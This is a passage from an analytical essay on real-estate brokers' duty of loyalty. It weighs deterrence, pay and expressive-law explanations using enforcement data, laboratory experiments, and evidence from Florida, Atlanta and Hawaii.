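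Few of the penalties had much to do with disloyalty. Brobeck read 150 recent orders from Arizona, Hawaii, Illinois, Texas and West Virginia, and 94 of them concerned a criminal matter or the lack of a licence. Twenty consecutive Hawaiian decisions included ten fines for drunk driving and eight for an expired licence. If Florida's 277 actions divided in the same way, about 100 would concern all other offences, including mishandled rents and deposits.

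The usual penalty was a fine of between $500 and several thousand dollars, sometimes with a compulsory class. A $1,000 fine could not deter an agent with $5,000 to gain, even if the commission caught every breach. Any deterrence must come from the rarer loss of a licence, from damage to the agent's reputation or from lawsuits. Commissions cannot order an agent to repay a client, so clients have little reason to complain to them. Brobeck cites a survey in which a third of Americans said they would take a serious complaint about an agent to the state commission, and 28 per cent said they would go to none of the bodies listed.

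Lawsuits are rarer but potentially far more expensive. In a newsletter, the National Association of Realtors reviewed the 2018 cases it had found on the duties brokers owe as agents. The most common claim was breach of fiduciary duty. Courts decided liability in 41 of these cases, and the newsletter names three that the broker or agent lost, although one of its tables puts the losses at five out of 44. The three awards were $571,635, about $202,000 and $97,000, an average of roughly $290,000. If every successful claim cost an agent that much, proving one breach in 58 would be enough to deter a conflicted action worth $5,000.

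Nobody knows whether real breaches reach that rate. The newsletter covers only cases its compilers found, and its liability figures leave out settlements, which also cost agents money. Clients are also more likely to sue over large losses, so the average award overstates what a typical breach would cost. Some of the claims were weak, so the low success rate does not show that claims rarely succeed when the broker was disloyal.

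Enforcement may be low because agents fear the sanction and behave well, or because they behave badly where no one can see it. Brobeck himself thinks the power to fine brokers and withdraw licences "certainly deters" fraud and deception. The studies of steering and hurried sales support the second explanation for disloyal advice, which leaves less evidence than a stolen deposit.

### Vague standards

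Loyalty and care are general standards, so a client who relies on them has to show what a loyal agent would have done, which takes lawyers and expert witnesses. In one of the three cases that brokers lost, a Connecticut court awarded $19,080 in compensation, $75,000 in punitive damages and $108,026 in legal fees. If the court had awarded only the compensation, the plaintiff would have been about $89,000 out of pocket after paying the legal fees. Most clients with a claim of that size would be sensible to drop it, and agents can predict this.

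Sitkoff accepts that standards are costly to apply and hard to predict, but he thinks courts and legislatures reduce the problem over time. Past decisions show how a standard applies to familiar situations, and courts and legislatures add specific rules to supplement it. For instance, a trustee must keep adequate records, so a beneficiary who finds none does not have to argue about what care requires. This reply works best for conduct that leaves a trace, since it is much harder to write a rule about how enthusiastically a broker should recommend an offer.

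### Safe harbours and box-ticking

Specific rules can also fail when they become a safe harbour, a list of steps that counts as compliance. The adviser in the third row of the table faces an expected sanction of $8,000 and therefore gives up the $5,000. If a new rule protected any adviser who completes a questionnaire, records her reasons and obtains a signature, and these steps took $200 of her time, she could do the paperwork, sell the worse product and keep $4,800. The client would then be worse off, even though the duty had become clearer and cheaper to apply.

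Disclosure can have a similar effect. In *White v. Miller*, a Tennessee case in the newsletter, home sellers complained that their broker had collected commission from both sides. A trial court first ordered the broker to forfeit the commission. After an appeal, the courts found no breach, because the contract had disclosed that the broker might receive pay from both. The sellers may not have been harmed, but a broker reading the case would learn that such a clause can protect the commission.

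Sitkoff would keep the general duty in force behind the specific rules, so that an agent who follows every rule and still harms the client remains open to a claim for disloyalty. Whether this works depends on the legal effect of completing the listed steps. If the steps are a minimum, a missing record makes a breach easier to prove and *p* rises, but if they are a complete defence, *p* falls almost to zero for anyone who completes them. Some steps also help clients directly, since a client who learns about the adviser's extra $5,000 can buy elsewhere. Facciolo doubts that disclosure and consent protect clients well enough, and would rather ban particular conflicts outright.

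### When agents pass on the cost

A different difficulty, according to Easterbrook and Fischel, is that agents can charge for a stricter duty. They compare it to a law requiring every flat to have three bedrooms. Landlords would charge more, and tenants who wanted one bedroom would be worse off. Similarly, a broker who must personally investigate every share he recommends will raise his commission, and some customers would have preferred cheaper service. Changing an agent's duty may therefore also change its pay.

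By the same reasoning, agents in a competitive market should charge less once a legislature frees them from a costly duty. But Brobeck (2019) found no evidence that neutral brokers earn less. The duty of loyalty may have cost brokers little because clients so rarely enforced it, or commissions may respond weakly to costs of any kind, as the evidence on steering suggests. The first explanation fits the deterrence view, but the second is just as possible if the duty was expensive.

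### Predictions for new and abolished duties

If duties work by deterrence, the effect of a reform should depend on how much it changes *pL*. For products that still paid commission, Australia's best-interests duty should have improved advice only where it exposed advisers to a serious risk of having to pay for bad advice. The same wording should have more effect in a state where clients can sue and recover their legal fees than in one that relies on an underfunded regulator.

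On this view, agents who gain little from breaking the duty would respond first, and some agents would switch to disloyalty that is harder to prove, such as not mentioning a good product.

If the deterrence view is right, replacing brokers' duty of loyalty with neutrality should do the most harm where clients used to bring claims and win them. Given Florida's enforcement record, the average change should be small. The pay view also predicts a small change, so finding one would not decide between the two views. A reform that made breaches much easier to prove but left commissions unchanged could distinguish them, because only the deterrence view predicts that agents would start selling different products.

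Evidence would count against the deterrence view if it showed that agents kept taking conflicted actions after the expected sanction had clearly risen above the gain, or that they changed their conduct under a new duty that no one could enforce.

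## The view that a duty can change conduct without a penalty

Some laws seem to work with little enforcement. Dog owners in Berkeley, California, reportedly began cleaning up after their dogs once the city required it, and the air in American airports reportedly improved after "no smoking" signs went up. The law professor Robert Cooter used both cases to illustrate the expressive effect of law, a change in conduct caused by a law's message, apart from any penalty it carries. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, objects that neither case has a control group. The streets of San Francisco, which had no such law, may have become cleaner too.

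If the duty of loyalty has an expressive effect, a legislature can change what agents do without changing their commissions or their risk of being sued. Agents would comply because they are reluctant to break the duty, or because disloyalty would lose them business.

### Conscience, other people and the client

A duty may change what an agent thinks is right. Cooter argued that people internalise legal norms and then feel guilty about breaking them, even in private. Cass Sunstein, another American law professor, argued that a law can also change the social norm about a practice, which then shapes what people want to do.

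Richard McAdams, also a law professor, puts more weight on what people expect others to do. Drivers keep to the side of the road required by law for their own safety, because they expect everyone else to use it. Similarly, if each broker in a town would show low-commission homes as long as rivals did, a duty to show them could lead all the brokers to start doing so together. McAdams also argues that people learn from a law what others approve of. A broker who reads that the legislature has condemned steering may expect colleagues to think less of anyone who does it.

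Finally, a duty may change what the client knows and asks for. Dharmapala and McAdams argue that a new law can reveal facts; for example, a smoking ban may alert people to the dangers of smoke. Funk adds that a law can make people more willing to voice disapproval they already felt. A seller who learns that her broker owes her loyalty may ask why he prefers the lower offer, even if she would never sue.

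Some evidence suggests that laws affect people's views of right and wrong. Lane and colleagues (2023) present evidence that law has a causal influence on social norms. Hermstrüwer and Khesali (2025), in *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law*, review studies of conduct that becomes illegal at a fixed threshold, such as a speed limit. In these studies, people's opinion of the conduct changes abruptly at the threshold, although driving slightly above the limit is hardly more dangerous than driving slightly below it.

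### Changing the duty while the payoffs stay fixed

*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment that varied a stated duty but kept the reward for obeying it constant. In the experiment, 108 students at the University of Siena were put into groups of six and given 20 tokens each. They could keep their tokens or put them into a common pool, which paid every member 0.3 tokens for each token in it, so contributing one token earned the group 1.8 tokens but returned only 0.3 to the giver.

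The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, though students could still give any amount. The computer checked each student with a probability of one in twelve. A student who had given too little then lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum, and one who had given more gained 1.2 for every token above it. If a student gives *a* tokens, the group gives *A* in total and the minimum is *m*, the student's expected payoff is

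*20 − a + 0.3A + 0.1(a − m)*

Giving one more token changes this by −1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.6, whatever the minimum, so a student who cared only about money would have given nothing in every session.

Galbiati and Vertova also wanted to separate the effect of conscience from the effect of expectations about others. They asked the students to guess what the others had given, and to say how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. In every group, one randomly chosen student's answers to the second question counted for real money.

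| Required minimum | Average contribution | Expected from others | Average offer across all assumed levels of others' giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

Students gave 81 per cent more when the minimum was 16 than when it was zero. They also expected about 5 tokens more from the others, which would lead anyone who likes to match others' giving to contribute more. But expectations were not the whole cause, because students offered 4.8 tokens more at the higher minimum even when told to assume the same level of giving by others.

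The minimum of 4 had no statistically significant effect on actual contributions. Students already gave twice that amount when the minimum was zero, so the duty required less than they were already giving. Their contributions did not fall to 4 either. If a legislature lowers brokers' duties to honesty and care, brokers may likewise continue to do more than the law requires.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Galbiati and Vertova ran only one session for each minimum, so anything unusual about a session could have affected the comparison. The penalties also mattered more to students who disliked risk. A student who gave nothing had a one-in-twelve chance of losing 19.2 tokens when the minimum was 16, but no chance of a loss when it was zero. Galbiati and Vertova checked that differences in attitudes to risk did not explain their result. In *How laws affect behavior* (2014), they removed the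 incentives from some games and still found that a stated duty had a sizeable effect.

The effect faded with repetition. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) had groups play the game repeatedly and found that a stated duty could slow the decline in contributions but not stop it. An unexpected increase in the minimum contribution temporarily revived giving. An unexpected reduction did not affect the decline, which gives some reason to doubt that conduct loosens when a legislature removes a duty.

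A small incentive seems to help a duty's effect last. Galbiati and Vertova (2014) found that contributions stayed high when a stated duty came with incentives too weak to make giving profitable. Several Swiss cantons had a similar combination in their election laws.

### Swiss voting duties and token fines

In 1951, five Swiss cantons (member states) required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually one franc (less than a dollar). Four of them later repealed the duty. Funk compared turnout in these cantons with turnout in the rest of the country at national elections from 1951 to 1999, and estimated that repeal reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points. The published version of her paper, *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk 2007), again reports a significant fall.

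Funk used postal voting to test whether people had been voting to save a franc. The cantons introduced it at different times, and it spared citizens a trip to the polls, but it did not raise turnout significantly. If saving people that much time and effort made so little difference, saving them one franc probably mattered even less.

The cantons differ widely, which the average does not show. Each range in the table includes estimates that weight all cantons equally and estimates that weight larger cantons more heavily.

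| Canton | Turnout attributed to the duty (percentage points) | After allowing for the canton's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 16.5 to 18.4 | 14.3 to 14.6 |
| St. Gallen | 7.4 to 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 4.7 to 7.9 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Zurich | 0.7 to 1.5 | −5.7 to −5.2 |

Only Aargau shows a large effect under both methods. In St. Gallen, turnout had dropped sharply before the repeal, so the drop may have caused the repeal. Funk warns that the trends absorb nearly all the variation in the data, which makes the right-hand column a harsh test. Still, the evidence for a large expressive effect comes mainly from Aargau.

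Aargau also had higher turnout than the others, still about 80 per cent when it repealed the duty, compared with 40 to 50 per cent elsewhere. Funk suggests that a repeal has more effect where most people obey the law, because more people have a habit to give up and the social norm is stronger.

Zurich had raised its fine from 1 franc to 10. There are hints in Funk's data that turnout fell as the fine rose, and she suggests that citizens came to see the fine as the price of staying at home. She compares this to an experiment by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late once there was a fine for doing so. But nearly all the variation in fines came from Zurich, so this is speculative. Even a one-franc fine did more than state a duty, because the yearly bill reminded citizens that they should have voted, and the officials who collected the money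 knew who had not.

In 2015, the Indian state of Karnataka made voting in village elections compulsory but set no penalty. Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan reported in 2025 that the law raised turnout by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. This is close to Funk's average, although she measured the effect of removing a duty.

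### Taking money that seems deserved

Voting takes little effort and harms nobody, whereas a conflicted action takes money from a client. Hermstrüwer and Khesali studied something closer to a conflicted action. Two people competed at a task that required effort, and the winner could then take some of the loser's money without any risk of punishment. The winners could tell themselves that they had earned the money, as a broker might after months of work on a sale.

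On average, the winners took slightly more than half of the loser's money. Some groups had first voted on whether such taking was acceptable. Winners who learned the result of the vote took less than winners in groups that had not voted, and were less likely to take anything. A vote with a hidden result had no significant effect, so thinking about the question was not enough to restrain people. A new duty may therefore have little effect on brokers who never hear that their legislature or their colleagues have condemned a practice.

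Some laws fail even when people know about them. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show how a law that runs against a firmly held social norm can fail to have an expressive effect. Hermstrüwer and Khesali cite interviews in which Silicon Valley engineers said that moral principles led them to obey trade secret law, but this respect did not extend to sharing files online. A duty not to steer might meet similar resistance in an office where everyone regards a high commission as fair pay.

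### When disclosure makes advice worse

Lawmakers often require agents to disclose their conflicts of interest, hoping that clients will then treat the advice with caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can instead leave clients worse off.

In their experiment, volunteers called estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who had better information about the jar, sent them suggested values. Some advisers earned whatever their estimator earned. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one condition, the estimator learned of this incentive from a handwritten note, and in another, nobody mentioned it.

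Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, and that the estimators did not allow enough for the exaggeration. Disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'. Suppose a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20 and the estimator takes off $1, so she guesses $19. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $25 and she takes off $4, so she guesses $21, which is further from the true value even though she discounted the advice more.

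Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, looked for the causes. In one of their studies, people estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh with help from advisers who knew what comparable houses had sold for. Disclosure again reduced the estimators' earnings. Many advisers exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, though a smaller group exaggerated less because they feared that obvious exaggeration would backfire. The other cause was moral licence, the feeling that one good act excuses a later bad one. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had already been warned.

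Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice to roll for a prize. Die A was worth more than twice as much as die B on average, but some advisers earned a prize only if the person they advised picked B. When these advisers recommended B, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if the adviser kept quiet about the conflict of interest, and 81 per cent did so if the adviser disclosed it. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt that refusing it would amount to accusing the adviser. The effect shrank when the disclosure came from someone else, when people chose in private, or when they had time to think.

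A Florida seller whose broker asks her to sign a consent to neutrality is in a similar position. She may be embarrassed to refuse, and the broker may feel entitled to stop putting her first once she has signed.

Disclosure does protect clients under other conditions. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one. This happened only if they received both opinions together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Other researchers found that disclosure may work better when clients can punish biased advisers or see the results of many rounds of advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply to real professions, because the experiments made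 it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had a reputation to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. Hawaii's law requiring brokers to disclose dual agency offers a test using actual house sales and commissions.

### From 2 euros to a commission

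The stakes in these experiments were small. In Siena, students who faced the 16-token minimum gave 6.75 tokens more than those who faced none. Each extra token given cost the student 0.6 tokens, for a total of about 4 tokens. Average earnings were 14 euros, or roughly 29 tokens under the payoff formula, so the duty led each student to give up about 2 euros.

Suppose a new duty makes disloyalty feel $300 worse to every agent. It would deter a broker who stands to gain $155 by hurrying a sale, the figure implied by Levitt and Syverson's Chicago data. It would not deter an adviser who expects to be $3,000 better off from selling the wrong product, after allowing for the risk of a sanction. The duty should therefore have more effect on small betrayals than on large ones, provided that agents recognise the small ones as betrayals, which they often may not. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*,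 a dissertation that shares its title with the coin-jar paper, cites research suggesting that most biased advice is unintentional. An agent who sincerely believes that a quick sale is good for the client would not feel guilty about it, even under a new duty.

Professional work also differs from the experiments in ways that could strengthen a duty's effect. The students in Siena were anonymous, whereas a broker usually meets the seller and may have chosen the work partly to help people. Brokers and advisers also have colleagues whose good opinion they value. But they face the same temptation in sale after sale, and in the repeated games a stated duty lost its effect. A duty to be loyal is also much less clear than a minimum of 16 tokens, so agents can decide that what they already do is loyal enough.

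### Predictions for new and repealed duties

If duties have expressive effects, agents should respond to a new duty even where nobody can enforce it. They should respond more to a specific, well-publicised duty than to a general one, and more when the duty demands better conduct than is customary. The improvement should be greatest soon after the duty takes effect and may then fade unless regulators, employers or clients keep reminding agents of it.

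The same reasoning implies that repealing a duty can lead people to do less of what it required, even if it was never enforced. Hermstrüwer and Khesali cite a study of the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who had changed their behaviour because of the rules changed it back after the rules ended. The evidence from Aargau also supports this, and implies that service to clients should fall most where brokers had generally been loyal. But in Galbiati and Vertova's repeated games, a lower minimum did no visible harm, so brokers may carry on as before.

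This view is easiest to test on conduct that clients could never have challenged in court, such as how hard a broker bargains. The expected sanction for bargaining half-heartedly is close to zero under both the old duty and neutrality. If brokers bargain less hard after the change while their commission stays the same, the threat of a lawsuit cannot be the reason.

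## From loyal representative to neutral broker: evidence from real-estate law

If pay determines how brokers behave, those who lose their duty of loyalty but keep their commission should serve clients much as before. If liability matters, service should get worse where clients could previously have sued and won. If the duty itself influences brokers, service should get worse even where clients could not have won.

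Not every reform of brokers' duties tests these predictions. A legislature can change whom a broker serves, what the broker must tell clients, or how much loyalty the broker owes. Florida has changed all three since 1997, so its experience is hard to interpret without evidence from places that changed one at a time. There is evidence from Atlanta on whom brokers serve and from Hawaii on what they must disclose.

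### How Florida's brokers became neutral

American brokers in the same area share their listings, so a broker can show a buyer houses listed by other brokers. Under the traditional rules, a broker who did this usually became a subagent of the seller, with the same duty to get the seller a good price as the listing broker. Boggs, in *Real Estate Brokerage and Agency in Florida*, explains that buyers who understood this arrangement often disliked it. A buyer might tell a broker the most she could afford without realising that he was working for the seller. As complaints and lawsuits grew, states made brokers say whom they represented, and more brokers began to represent buyers.

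Florida's new law took effect on 1 October 1997. It allowed brokers to act as single agents for either side or as transaction brokers. It also abolished disclosed dual agency, in which a broker had owed modified fiduciary duties to both buyer and seller. A broker who handled both sides of a sale therefore no longer owed loyalty to either. According to Boggs, state regulators and the Florida Association of Realtors had drafted the law together before the 1997 legislative session, so many brokers could have prepared for it months in advance.

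The 1997 law required brokers to tell people at first contact that they did not yet represent them, and later to describe in writing their duties as single agents or neutral transaction brokers. The Florida Senate's *2002 Florida Statutes* (2002) still required the written description from transaction brokers and contained no presumption about a broker's role. The Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 2238* (2003) then made transaction broker the presumed role and set a date on which transaction brokers could stop giving the written description. Miami Realtors' *Florida Authorized Brokerage Relationships* (2024) dates the presumption from 1 July 2003.

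| From | Permitted roles and default | Written notice of the neutral role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1997 | Single agent or transaction broker, with no default | Required |
| 1 July 2003 | Transaction broker, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing | Required |
| 1 July 2008 | Transaction broker, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing | Not required |

Florida's legislature passed the presumption and the end of the notice requirement together in 2003. Florida Realtors' *State of Florida Brokerage Agency Disclosure Laws & Requirements* confirms that the notice requirement expired in 2008. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Shows that Most Florida Real Estate Agents Work as Facilitators* (2022) instead places the presumption about a decade after 1998. A researcher who looked for the effect of neutrality in 2008 would be studying the end of the notice, five years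 after the default had changed.

The remaining paperwork gives brokers a reason to start out neutral. A single agent must describe the duties of that role in writing, and must get the seller's signed consent before becoming neutral to help a buyer as well. A broker who is neutral from the start avoids both steps. *Does Transaction Brokerage in Florida Serve the Interest of Home Buyers* (Brobeck, 2022) lists other attractions, including faster sales and less legal liability, and quotes a Florida broker who summed up the appeal as "liability and profitability".

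When Florida changed brokers' duties, it may also have changed their incentives. Even if the commission rate stayed the same, a firm with neutral brokers could more easily keep both halves of the commission, because its brokers no longer had to ask a client to give up loyal representation.

In 2025, two Florida lawmakers proposed adding to brokers' duties. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 805* (2025) would have required brokers to advertise a house to the general public within a day of the listing contract starting, unless the seller signed a form opting out. Brokers would also have had to answer enquiries from buyers' brokers. The bill covered single agents and transaction brokers alike and left the presumption of neutrality in place. The advertising duty would have been easy to enforce, since anyone can check whether a house appears on a public website. The bill and its Senate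 companion both died in committee on 16 June 2025 (Florida Senate, *SB 1770*, 2025).

Colorado also has transaction brokers and prohibits dual agency. According to *Causation of Dual Agency Transactions?* (Li and Waller, 2018), it allows designated agency, in which a firm assigns one of its agents to the seller and another to the buyer. The Consumer Federation of America counts 17 states with some form of neutral brokerage and names Florida as the only one where brokers need not disclose it. Comparing Colorado with Florida could therefore help separate the effect of neutrality from the effect of clients not knowing about it.

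Banning dual agency does not remove the conflict of interest that commissions create. Li and Waller write that eight states prohibit dual agency, but that all fifty allow a broker to earn the commission on both sides of a sale.

### What Florida's neutral brokers earn and do

Brobeck wrote his 2022 report for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that wants Florida to restore the notice. Most of the report is criticism of neutral brokerage, but it also contains some of the few figures on how common the role is and what it pays.

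The listing service in Jacksonville requires agents to record their legal role. Brobeck examined 500 consecutive sales there in late 2021. Seventy-six per cent of listing agents were transaction brokers (the neutral role), 20 per cent were single agents and 4 per cent had no brokerage relationship with the seller. Many sellers may have accepted a neutral agent without choosing one. In a poll of 286 Floridians, 48 per cent thought that most buyers and sellers work with an agent who legally represents their best interests, and only 35 per cent thought the agent represents neither side.

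To compare pay, Brobeck examined 500 consecutive sales in each of four markets: Jacksonville, Orlando, Naples and Miami. The listings showed the commission offered to the buyer's broker as a single agent and as a transaction broker. The two offers differed in only 24 of the 2,000 sales. Single agents were offered more in 12 of these and transaction brokers in five, while the other seven listings gave a commission for only one role. The offers were usually 2.5 or 3 per cent of the price.

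These figures support the assumption that a broker can stop owing loyalty to a client without losing pay. However, they cover only the commission offered to the buyer's side in a single year. If neutral brokerage is cheaper to provide, competition could have lowered commissions for both loyal and neutral brokers since 1997, and comparing the two in 2021 would not reveal the drop.

Brobeck also argues that many neutral brokers still take their customer's side. A broker who had represented only buyers for decades told him that the transaction brokers he dealt with "negotiated hard on behalf of the sellers". Another broker, who works only as a single agent, said that most neutral brokers regularly make suggestions and negotiate for their customers. A real-estate lawyer described the same practice. Both brokers offer the loyal service that neutral brokers do not, so they had little reason to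 flatter their competitors. But three opinions are not enough to establish what most Florida brokers do.

Brobeck also cautions that his witnesses usually met neutral brokers on the other side of a sale, while representing a client of their own. A neutral broker may bargain harder when the other side has a loyal agent. If so, the witnesses saw neutral brokers bargain harder than they do in most Florida sales, which probably involve a neutral broker on each side or the same one on both.

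He calls this advocacy illegal, which the statute only partly supports. In the 1997 wording that Boggs reproduces, a neutral broker would not "work to represent one party to the detriment of the other party". By 2002, the legislature had limited this rule to brokers who act as transaction brokers for both parties, and the limit remains in the Florida Senate's current text. A neutral broker who helps only the seller, while another broker helps the buyer, does not obviously break that rule by asking for a higher price. Brobeck relies on a separate rule that stops neutral brokers from revealing either side's price limits, but a broker can press for a better offer without revealing them.

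If neutral brokers do bargain as hard as loyal ones, the complaint that their customers are overcharged is weaker, because those customers would be getting the service they paid for. They would be worse off only when the service failed, because they would have no remedy. Brobeck's witnesses agreed that these customers lack a remedy. One said that lawyers no longer take cases from people harmed by a transaction broker, because proving that the broker had implicitly agreed to be an agent takes too much work.

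The testimony does not favour any one of the three views. Brokers might still bargain for customers because their pay has not changed, because they had little fear of lawsuits even under the old duty, or because they see helping customers as part of the job regardless of the statute. The expressive view would be weaker if brokers had bargained hard under the old duty, learned that the law no longer required it, and kept doing so. But Brobeck did not study brokers before 1997, and many customers still expect loyalty, which may sustain the old norm.

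Brobeck also did not compare sale prices. His Jacksonville sample, with about 380 neutral brokers and 100 single agents, would have been too small to reliably detect any but a large difference. If the prices of otherwise similar houses typically vary by 20 per cent, the gap would have had to be larger than about 6 per cent. The sellers who had single agents may also have been better informed than the rest, and so might have got higher prices with either kind of broker.

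### Atlanta: agents who began to serve buyers

The clearest price evidence comes from Atlanta, where changes in the law hastened a shift from agents who served sellers to agents who served buyers, rather than to neutral brokers. In *Does It Matter Whom an Agent Serves?*, Curran and Schrag (2000) found that prices of relatively expensive houses fell significantly after the shift, while prices of cheaper houses did not change significantly. Both kinds of house sold faster.

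If agents kept the usual commission, their pay still rose with the price of the house. An agent working with a buyer had the same financial reason to want a high price before and after the change, yet expensive houses sold for less after it. Pay alone does not easily explain this. But the incentive was small. An agent who keeps 1.5 per cent of the price loses $300 when a buyer pays $20,000 less, so the result in Atlanta does not show that a duty would outweigh a commission worth thousands.

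This result could have arisen without agents working harder for buyers. *Optimal Agency Relationships in Search Markets* (Curran and Schrag, 2000), a theoretical paper, models the difference between the two systems as a difference in information. An agent who serves the seller tells the seller what the buyer is willing to pay, while an agent who serves the buyer keeps it secret. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $520,000 for a house and the owner would accept $480,000. An owner who knows the buyer's limit can hold out for close to $520,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $500,000, so the agent's silence would save the buyer about $20,000.

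This duty of silence is narrow and definite, like the minimum contribution in the Siena experiments, so the Atlanta result may be better evidence about confidentiality than about loyalty in general. Florida's neutral brokers still owe this duty, so a seller who loses her single agent keeps that protection.

The shorter selling times also matter for judging the reform, because a lower price only moves money from seller to buyer without changing their combined gain. In Curran and Schrag's model, buyers and sellers together gain more when agents serve buyers if people expect to spend less time in the market under that system. On this reasoning, buyers in Atlanta gained more than sellers lost.

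The study's evidence is limited because the law sped up a change already under way, so some agents would have begun to serve buyers without it. The data also come from one city, where other events at the time could have affected prices. A boom would have shortened selling times too, but it should have raised prices, so it is unlikely to explain both results. A change in demand only for expensive houses is harder to rule out.

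Florida's reform could have left prices unchanged even if it made brokers less loyal. In Atlanta, brokers' loyalty shifted from sellers to buyers, whereas neutral brokers may give both sides less help than before. If weak bargaining by their brokers costs the seller and the buyer $5,000 each, the effects cancel out and the price stays the same.

### Hawaii: agents who had to disclose the conflict

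In 1984, Hawaii required agents to tell the buyer and seller in writing when both sides' agents worked for the same firm. The law did not cut the firm's commission or forbid the arrangement. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) compared about 2,000 home sales from before the law with about 2,000 from after it. The earlier sales date from 1977 to 1980 and the later ones from 1987 to 1989, according to a blog post, *The Cost Of Dual Agency In Real Estate Transactions*. Li and Waller also summarise the results.

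| Sales in which both agents worked for one firm | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sales | 43.8% | 28.1% |
| Price compared with other sales | 8% lower | 1.4% lower |
| Selling time compared with other sales | 8.5% shorter | 8.1% shorter |

On a $300,000 house, the seller's loss from using the same firm as the buyer fell from $24,000 to $4,200, a large change for a law that required only a written notice. The result differs from the laboratory experiments in which disclosure made advice worse. One likely reason is that participants in those experiments could not replace their adviser, whereas a seller in Hawaii who learned of the conflict could insist on more viewings, ask for a different agent or refuse a low offer.

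The law might have improved conduct, or it might have driven away the worst deals. The share of same-firm sales fell by 15.7 percentage points, so more than a third of them disappeared. Suppose that no remaining agent behaved any differently. The 28.1 per cent of sales that stayed within one firm would then have had a 1.4 per cent discount all along. For the average discount among all same-firm sales to have been 8 per cent before the law, the sales that disappeared must have had an average discount of

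*(43.8 × 8 − 28.1 × 1.4) / 15.7 = 19.8 per cent*

It is hard to believe that so many sellers were losing a fifth of their homes' value. If the estimates are right, some agents who kept making same-firm sales probably got their clients better prices after the law, though much of the change could still have occurred because the worst deals stopped happening.

Sales within one firm remained about 8 per cent faster than other sales after prices recovered. They should have slowed down if agents had been selling houses quickly by persuading owners to accept low offers. Agents may have been faster mainly because they already knew a suitable buyer, and the low prices may have been a separate problem that the notice helped to correct.

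The seven years between the two samples are the study's main weakness. A change in the kind of house that firms sold to their own buyers would distort the comparison. Firms might, for example, have begun to keep better houses for those buyers by the late 1980s. A general rise or fall in Hawaiian house prices would not distort it. Growth in firm size is a less convincing explanation, since it would have raised the share of sales made within a firm, and that share fell.

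Even if the law caused the whole improvement, the notice could have worked in several ways. Sellers who knew of the conflict could bargain more carefully. They could also complain or sue more easily, which would have raised the expected sanction for agents. Some agents may have been embarrassed to recommend a low offer from their own firm's client. The result counts against the simplest form of the pay view, in which a change of duty achieves nothing while commissions stay the same. It fits a version in which agents take less from clients who are paying attention.

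Florida moved in the opposite direction when it let its notice requirement for neutral brokers expire. If Hawaii's sellers did better because they knew of the conflict, Florida's sellers may have done worse after 2008, even though neither brokers' duties nor their pay changed then. But clients do not necessarily learn anything from a required notice. In a survey of home buyers that Li and Waller cite, many were not sure whether they had received the agency disclosure documents. If clients in Florida had not read the notice either, removing it would have made little difference.

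### Conflicts when one firm has both clients

More recent studies compare sales in which one firm handles both sides with other sales under the same law. They measure how much harm remains for a duty to prevent, but not the effect of changing the duty.

Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, analysed 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, between 2004 and 2007. They found that dual agency, in which one firm acts for both sides, had no overall effect on sale prices, but this average combined two opposing effects, one that could harm sellers and one that could harm buyers. If half of dual-agency sales closed 2 per cent too low and the other half 2 per cent too high, for example, the average effect would be zero, but either the seller or the buyer would lose $10,000 on every $500,000 house. Kadiyali and colleagues accepted that dual agency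 distorts the market somewhat, but found little evidence that a ban would make people better off overall.

The study could have missed some harm to sellers for two reasons. First, Kadiyali and colleagues controlled for the original asking price, which helps adjust for differences between houses and owners. But if an agent had talked an owner into asking too little, comparing the house with others at the same asking price would miss the loss. Second, the listing records did not show whether the agent who brought the buyer represented the buyer or was a subagent of the seller. Subagents owed their loyalty to the seller and probably raised prices. If the sample mixed them with true dual agents who lowered prices, the average effect would be closer to zero than the real effect of dual agency.

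The Long Island result is closer to Hawaii's after 1984 than before. Disclosure may be part of the reason. Li and Waller wrote in 2018 that every state had some disclosure requirement, although Florida's no longer covered neutral brokers. But the two studies used different methods, and the Long Island sales took place during a housing boom, when sellers could expect competing offers.

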